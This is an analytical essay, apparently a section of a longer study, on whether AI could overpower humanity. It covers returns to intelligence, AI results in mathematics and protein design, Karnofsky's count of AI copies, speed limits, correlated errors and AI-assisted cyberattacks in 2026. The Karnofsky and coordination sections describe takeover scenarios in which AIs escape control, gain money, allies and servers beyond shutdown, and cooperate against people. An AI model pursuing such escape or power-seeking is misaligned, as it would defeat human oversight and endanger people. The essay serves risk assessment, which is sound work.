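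Earlier that month OpenAI had also published results on 372 groups of related problems, after asking a model to try about 4,000 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model used an average of three hours' computing per solution. If each group counts as one problem, it succeeded about 9% of the time. The low rate matters less because a failed attempt uses only computing time. In August, the computing needed to find solutions to ten other problems had cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

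Some of these results also support Yudkowsky's view that people make poor use of what they know. In May 2026 a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used tools that had been standard in another branch of mathematics for decades, as The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains. The mathematician Thomas Bloom thinks a human would have had to know that branch well, spend a long time on the problem and work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong. The disproof is better evidence than CRISPR that people have missed discoveries they could have made from existing knowledge, though it comes from a field where missing data wasn't the obstacle.

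A proof can't settle which equations describe the world. In September, Scientific American reported OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, sometimes give infinite speeds. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so the proof shows where the equations fail, but finding out what a real fluid does there may take experiments. Similarly, physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity and lack the observations to choose between them. Science 2.0 notes that AI might propose a better one, which would still have to be tested against data that nobody has collected yet.

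Calculations within established physics are more like mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). The remaining problem, which no other model solved either, was to find the differential equation behind a given curve, and its wording left the answer ambiguous. This is only one problem, but it resembles the difficulty with the apple, because when several equations fit, better calculation doesn't reveal which one the examiner intended.

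### When somebody has to make the protein

Protein design is a harder test for AI because a design that looks good on a computer may not work in a test tube. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests by the company's partner Onava. The main experiment tested minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, for example to block a signal that helps a cancer evade the immune system. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models proposed the chemical sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. The table shows this experiment and four others, using figures from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

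| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| Sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 | 13.1% |
| New sequences for known minibinders | 189 | 109 | 58% |
| Redesigned loops on six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The model succeeded much more often when it started from a protein already known to bind. Someone who stresses scarce data would expect this, since earlier laboratory work had already answered part of the question. Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's evidence against pure memorisation is that the model proposed two very different sequences for one new shape, and both showed signs of binding.

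Mathematics differs more in how results are checked than in the success rate, which was similar for the 4,000 problems. Lean checks a proof conclusively, while the software that screened the minibinders only predicted which ones would work, and 287 of the 322 it helped select showed no binding.

OpenAI acknowledges that 11% is lower than the rate reported in the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. That study, published by Joseph Watson and colleagues in 2023, reported a rate of 19%, roughly a hundred times that of earlier methods. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because choosing candidates more strictly or defining binding more loosely raises the rate.

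The hundredfold improvement is better evidence about the returns to intelligence than the difference between 11% and 19%. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs about 1,600 designs at a success rate of 0.19%, about 26 at GPT-6.2's 11%, and 15 at RFdiffusion's 19%. Better design has therefore replaced most of the trial and error. It can't replace much more, since even a perfect designer would have to make one protein. But 15 or 26 designs are already few enough to test at the same time, so for this task, scarce data offers little protection against a hostile AI with access to a laboratory.

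Harder targets need more attempts. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for a single target, and another target had only one. Binding is also just the first step. Markus Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, and that researchers would still have to test its stability and side effects. If a design had to pass three independent tests with an 11% chance each, only about one in 750 would pass them all. Soares's protein machines would have to do far more than bind, so the results don't show that an AI could build them with hardly any experiments.

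AI is speeding up some of the experiments too. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, in The News International, reports that at Yale, Anthropic's Claude controls laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms, and that one night can produce as much work as a person does in a week. This speed is possible because machines control every input and measure every output, and because the atoms respond almost at once, whereas cells still take days to grow.

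In biology, the gap between having an idea and testing it can be much wider. According to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*, Google's Co-Scientist took two days to propose a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. But without the experiments the team had already done, no one could have known that the proposal was right.

A better test of the scarce-data argument would be to count the laboratory trials each new model needs per success, using the same targets and definition of binding. If that number levelled off well above one while the models kept improving at mathematics, the argument would be much stronger. Researchers should also record the total time the trials take, because a model that needs three rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, may be slower than one that needs a hundred trials run at once.

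## The reply from speed, scale and coordination

Many high estimators think machines could overpower humanity because they can be copied so quickly, even if none ever thinks much better than a clever person. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. Some tasks, such as running a hundred laboratory trials at once, need more workers rather than cleverer ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes each AI has only about human ability, so a sceptic can't answer him just by saying that superhuman thinking would achieve little.

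### Three kinds of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways a system could outdo human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks far better, roughly as people think better than other animals. The limited-returns claim is mainly about quality. Bostrom expected any of the three to be able to build the other two eventually, so ruling out only one of them does not answer his argument.

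The more familiar case for doom relies on the quality of AI's intelligence. Karnofsky summarises it with Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which includes hacking, manipulating people and inventing weapons that overwhelm human armies. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and reject outright the idea that returns to intelligence are limited. They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program, where people can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed story of how AI would win. But chess has no chaos, hidden information or experiments, so a sceptic can accept their point about chess and still deny that the world is similar.

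Karnofsky thinks many readers will already find the superpowers convincing, but he doesn't want the argument to depend on them.

### From one training run to 300 million workers

His estimate of the number of AIs needs only two figures, both adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing AI will require. Training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Running it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second shows how much running time the developer could buy with the computing that went into training:

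$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

So the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These comparisons understate the labour available, because a copy can work all 168 hours of the week. About 1.3 billion people working 40 hours a week would be needed to match the copies' total hours.

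The number of copies depends heavily on the ratio of the training budget to the running cost. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and his training budget is ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036, the year he assumes. The report's central figures for both would give about 3 million copies instead of 300 million. He points out that the report's central estimate of how much training the AI will actually need is higher still, which would mean more copies at a later date. So if human-level AI turns out to be cheap to train, it arrives sooner but with a smaller initial workforce.

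Karnofsky expects the workforce to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run on less of it, so there might soon be billions of them.

To explain how software without a body could threaten people, he asks the reader to imagine hundreds of millions of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. AIs in that position could recruit allies, make money and acquire property where nobody could switch off their servers. He thinks people would do much of the work for them, since it would be profitable to put AI in charge of companies, robots and even weapons. Keeping AI scarce might not help, because a single system that escaped would find plenty of computing power for sale and few other AIs competing for it.

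Scarce data would still slow the routes to victory that involve inventing advanced weapons. Other routes, such as recruiting allies or taking over existing equipment, need much less new knowledge.

### Checking the figures against 2025 and 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times more. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030, well before 2036. But if a run the size of Grok 4's had produced human-level AI, the same amount of computing would have run only about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the number of people who work at one large technology company.

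AI companies don't have to rely on the hardware from a single training run, though. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that the company used about 10²⁵ FLOP a day to run its models. Over a year, that adds up to about seven times the compute used to train Grok 4. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy, OpenAI's daily usage would support about 1.2 million copies.

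Karnofsky may overestimate the compute needed to run an AI that matches one human worker. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token (a word or part of a word). It typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. These figures imply that matching one human worker takes between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is near the top of the range. This comparison applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can do.

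Epoch AI also compared the tokens GPT-5 produces with the words that go through a person's mind in a working day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's would give about 100,000. (Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by its figures it is about 70 times smaller.) Reasonable methods differ so much that no single count deserves much weight.

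In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) give the newest estimate, which covers the whole world. They started from expected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need and calculated how many agents the resulting chips could run. The table compares these counts with a single-company count from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. The exact range for frontier agents comes from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

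| Estimate | Hardware | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The computing from one training run, spread over a year | About 300 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million |
| AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing power | 1 million, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | The world's AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 | 33–171 million |
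| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | The same chips | 1.9 billion |

If they worked nonstop, the frontier agents in Li and Bye's estimate would work as many hours as 140 million to about 700 million full-time employees. Karnofsky's number is therefore plausible for the late 2020s, but for the whole industry rather than one developer.

The number of AIs could also rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in about 18 months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. AIs could outnumber human workers within a few years even without the explosive growth Karnofsky describes.

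Ability is the weaker part of the comparison. He assumes AIs that can do anything a person could do remotely, whereas Li and Bye count running sessions of whatever models exist. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The same models may be far better than any employee at mathematics, so "human level" is at best an average over very uneven skills.

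### Power is relative

The limited-returns claim concerns how much any mind can achieve, but whether AI could overpower people depends on how much more it could achieve than they could. Its human opponents would face the same chaotic weather, unpredictable politics and slow experiments. A side's mental output can be roughly modeled as the number of its workers, times their speed, times the quality of their thinking, and the claim limits only the quality. If limited returns held AI's quality to 1.2 times the best human level, an AI side with ten times as many workers, each ten times as fast, would still have 120 times the output of opponents at that human level.

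Chaos somewhat favours the weaker side, however. Suppose the result of a contest is the difference in skill plus luck drawn from a bell curve. If the stronger side's advantage equals one standard deviation of the luck, it wins 84% of the time, but if the luck is five times as large, it wins only 58% of the time. A sceptic is therefore right to say that uncertainty offers people, as the weaker side, some protection.

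This model doesn't justify a low estimate by itself, because even unlimited luck only reduces the weaker side's chance of losing to 50%. To justify a lower figure, a sceptic needs another reason, for example that a takeover requires many successes in a row and people only have to stop one of them. That reason would be weaker if an AI could retreat and try again, or correct its plans along the way.

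Power also depends on more than mental output. People start with the armies, the factories and the legal right to own things, and Grace's point about money and allies applies here. Karnofsky answers that people will hand over much of this voluntarily because AI will be useful. A sceptic could dispute that prediction about human choices without taking any position on the returns to intelligence.

### Speed, and waiting for the world

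Bostrom's book imagines a mind running ten thousand times as fast as a human brain, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It couldn't grow cells any faster. Let s be the share of a project that consists of waiting for the physical world, measured at human speed, and suppose the rest is thinking. If the mind becomes k times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

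$$\frac{1}{s+\dfrac{1-s}{k}}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It also lies behind Thorstad's example of an algorithm in which one-tenth of the steps can't be accelerated.

| Share spent waiting | Mind 10 times as fast | Mind 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If a fifth of a ten-year project is spent waiting, a mind 100 times as fast would finish it in 25 months, and no mind could finish it in less than 24. Returns to speed diminish severely in this case, and most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase.

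Yet finishing in two years what takes an opponent ten is a large advantage in an arms race. The table also shows how much the result depends on the project. Writing software, trading and negotiating by email involve little waiting, whereas biology and manufacturing involve a lot. Two people can therefore use the formula correctly and get different answers, because one expects AI to need a new weapon and sets s high, while the other expects it to gain influence through computers and money and sets s low.

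The formula also assumes that thinking can never replace waiting, which is probably too strict. Economists use a more general version with a parameter ρ, which, like θ in Jones's model, measures how badly the slowest part holds up the rest:

$$\left[s+(1-s)k^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Setting ρ = −1 gives Amdahl's law. As ρ rises towards zero, thinking can more easily replace waiting, and the maximum speed-up increases. With s = 0.5, infinitely fast thought would make a project only twice as fast if ρ is −1, but 32 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same kind of formula to AI software research, where the scarce input is computing power, and gets a maximum speed-up of about 30 times with ρ at −0.2. Amodei's view that intelligence finds ways around obstacles in effect assumes that ρ is close to zero. Nobody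 seems to have measured ρ for the projects that matter to a takeover.

### What a million copies add

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use at any moment, because writing the same paper twice is no better than writing it once. In farming, by contrast, doubling the number of farms and farmers at least doubles the harvest, because the new farms can do the same work as the old ones. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. A better simulator or a better way of dividing the work raises the limit, but somebody has to develop it first.

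Trammell's argument is about the pace of technological progress, and he still expects automated research to bring an explosion of it. But the argument applies equally to Karnofsky's 300 million workers, who can do the work of 300 million only if there are that many useful things to do at once.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Statistics gives a way to put a number on this. If N advisers are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with correlation r, then averaging their opinions is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

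$$\frac{1}{r+\dfrac{1-r}{N}}$$

This formula has the same form as the speed formula, with correlation in place of waiting. When r is 0.2, a million copies are equivalent to just under five independent advisers. The figure applies to a single shared judgement, such as whether a plan will work. It suggests that a huge population of copies could confidently make a mistake that a few dissenting humans would have caught. Shared weaknesses would also help defenders, because a trick that fools one copy may fool all of them.

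Much work doesn't require independent opinions, though. A million copies that each negotiate a different contract or inspect a different program need only a list of where each should start. Trammell also expects AIs to become less alike, because developers can alter artificial networks far more freely than anyone can alter brains, and could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than any human team.

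Trammell suggests finding the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. The results would be relevant to Karnofsky's argument as well as to forecasts of progress, particularly if researchers ran the test on tasks such as negotiation, where people would compete against the agents.

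### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky asks the reader to assume that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for other essays. His argument therefore supports a high probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI wins once it is seeking power and doing great damage, but has little bearing on the other premises.

Copies of one AI model could plausibly cooperate better than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with identical knowledge and share their records without years of training, and presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Human conspiracies often fail because the members want different things or can't trust each other. Copies might have neither problem, although giving them different instructions could give them conflicting aims.

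Different companies' models have less in common. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If one developer's model ran on a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, it would have between 3 million and 17 million frontier agents, and other people would have about nine times as many. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help if they are willing to side with each other against humans, because then only the total on each side matters. Carlsmith gave Aschenbrenner a similar answer. This is correct if rival AIs would take the same side, but Aschenbrenner disputes that they would.

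In *Situational Awareness*, which *Counting AGIs* quotes, Aschenbrenner forecasts perhaps 100 million human-equivalent AIs soon after AGI arrives, and expects them to run at ten times human speed shortly afterwards. His 2021 objection about rival powers is compatible with that forecast, because it never depended on AIs being few or slow.

The economist Robin Hanson accepts the premises more fully. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a future in which computer emulations of human brains vastly outnumber people, typically think roughly a thousand times as fast, and double the economy every month or so. Humans live off their investments. Hanson expects the emulations to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to deal with each other, so robbing humans would endanger everyone's contracts. He has generally put the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI at around 1% or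 less, partly because he thinks innovation comes from many small advances scattered across the economy, which rarely let one group get far ahead of the others.

Hanson's position shows that low estimators need not doubt the power of AI. He grants more speed and scale than Karnofsky asks for and rejects only the coordinated attack. His position offers limited comfort, however, because the era he describes lasts only a year or two of calendar time, and shared laws have often failed to protect groups that became economically useless to their neighbours. Hanson also expects our descendants, biological or artificial, to develop values that we would dislike, which some high estimators would count as part of the catastrophe.

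Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has put the risk of AI wiping out humanity much lower, at below 0.01%, which is less than the risk from an asteroid. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals, and that machines won't have it unless people build it in. LeCun also expects well-behaved AIs to police any that misbehave, which is a shorter form of Aschenbrenner's argument. Under the rules used for the forecasters' rationales, the policing argument and Hanson's reasons are adjacent statements at most, since none of them appeals to chaos, irreducible uncertainty or scarce data.

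LeCun's figure would be hard to reach through doubts about AI's power alone. With Carlsmith's other five probabilities unchanged, a total of 0.01% would require the chance that AI wins to be about 0.08%, even after it had done a trillion dollars of damage. That would take extraordinary confidence in the defenders if the AIs were as numerous as Karnofsky describes. LeCun doesn't need such confidence, because he thinks the conflict would never start.

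### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Real attacks on computer networks by people using AI agents provide some evidence on speed and scale. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used common tools and exploited no new kinds of weakness, but they could now attack faster and more persistently, at low cost. Some services went down and some systems were breached.

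This is what we would expect from Karnofsky's argument, because the attackers gained from quantity without having better ideas. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Richard Horne, who runs the Centre, likewise says that AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale, though it hasn't invented new ways to attack.

Researchers recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Sceptics can point out that the share attackers exploit has nevertheless stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Attackers also exploit flaws found by AI about as often as others. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*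 reports that they had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws from the first half of the year, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so a moderate difference might have gone unnoticed.

If the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, twice as many are exploited. At 1.4%, fewer than about 700 of the 2025 total would have been exploited, whereas VulnCheck added 1,363 to its catalogue of exploited flaws in 2026. Sceptics are right that finding flaws more cheaply didn't make each one more useful to an attacker, but Karnofsky's argument doesn't require that.

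Attackers also got somewhat faster. The median flaw they exploited in 2025 had been public for 120 days before the first attack. In the first half of 2026 the median fell to 80 days, and VulnCheck has measured a shorter delay since the summer. Going from 120 days to 80 is a speed-up of 1.5, which is tiny compared with how much faster AI writes code than people do. If every attacker had used AI that thought infinitely fast, the speed formula would imply that two-thirds of the original delay was waiting of some kind. Many attackers presumably weren't using AI, so the real share is probably lower.

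Ordinary precautions have kept much of their value. Horne's agency advises organisations to use existing tools and standards, which it says work against both AI-powered and conventional attacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. This supports the sceptics' view that more intelligent attackers face the same barriers as less intelligent ones. However, those figures stop at the end of August, just before the rise that the agency reported in the autumn.

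Defenders have AI too, but they have struggled to keep up with what it finds. Anthropic's Mythos identified 23,019 possible flaws, of which only 126 had appeared in the public record when VulnCheck reviewed the project. Some of the rest may have been false alarms or repairs in progress. But people can take weeks to confirm a flaw that AI finds in seconds, write a repair and persuade everyone to install it, and an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't finished. These delays hurt defenders more than attackers, so the speed formula, which sceptics usually cite as reassurance, is here a reason for concern.

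The attacks are poor evidence about coordination, since humans directed them and the agents weren't pursuing a common aim of their own. They do illustrate how repeated attempts raise the chance of success and how shared errors limit that gain. If a network stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. But if the attempts come from a thousand copies of an agent that all try the same thing, the chance stays at 0.1%.
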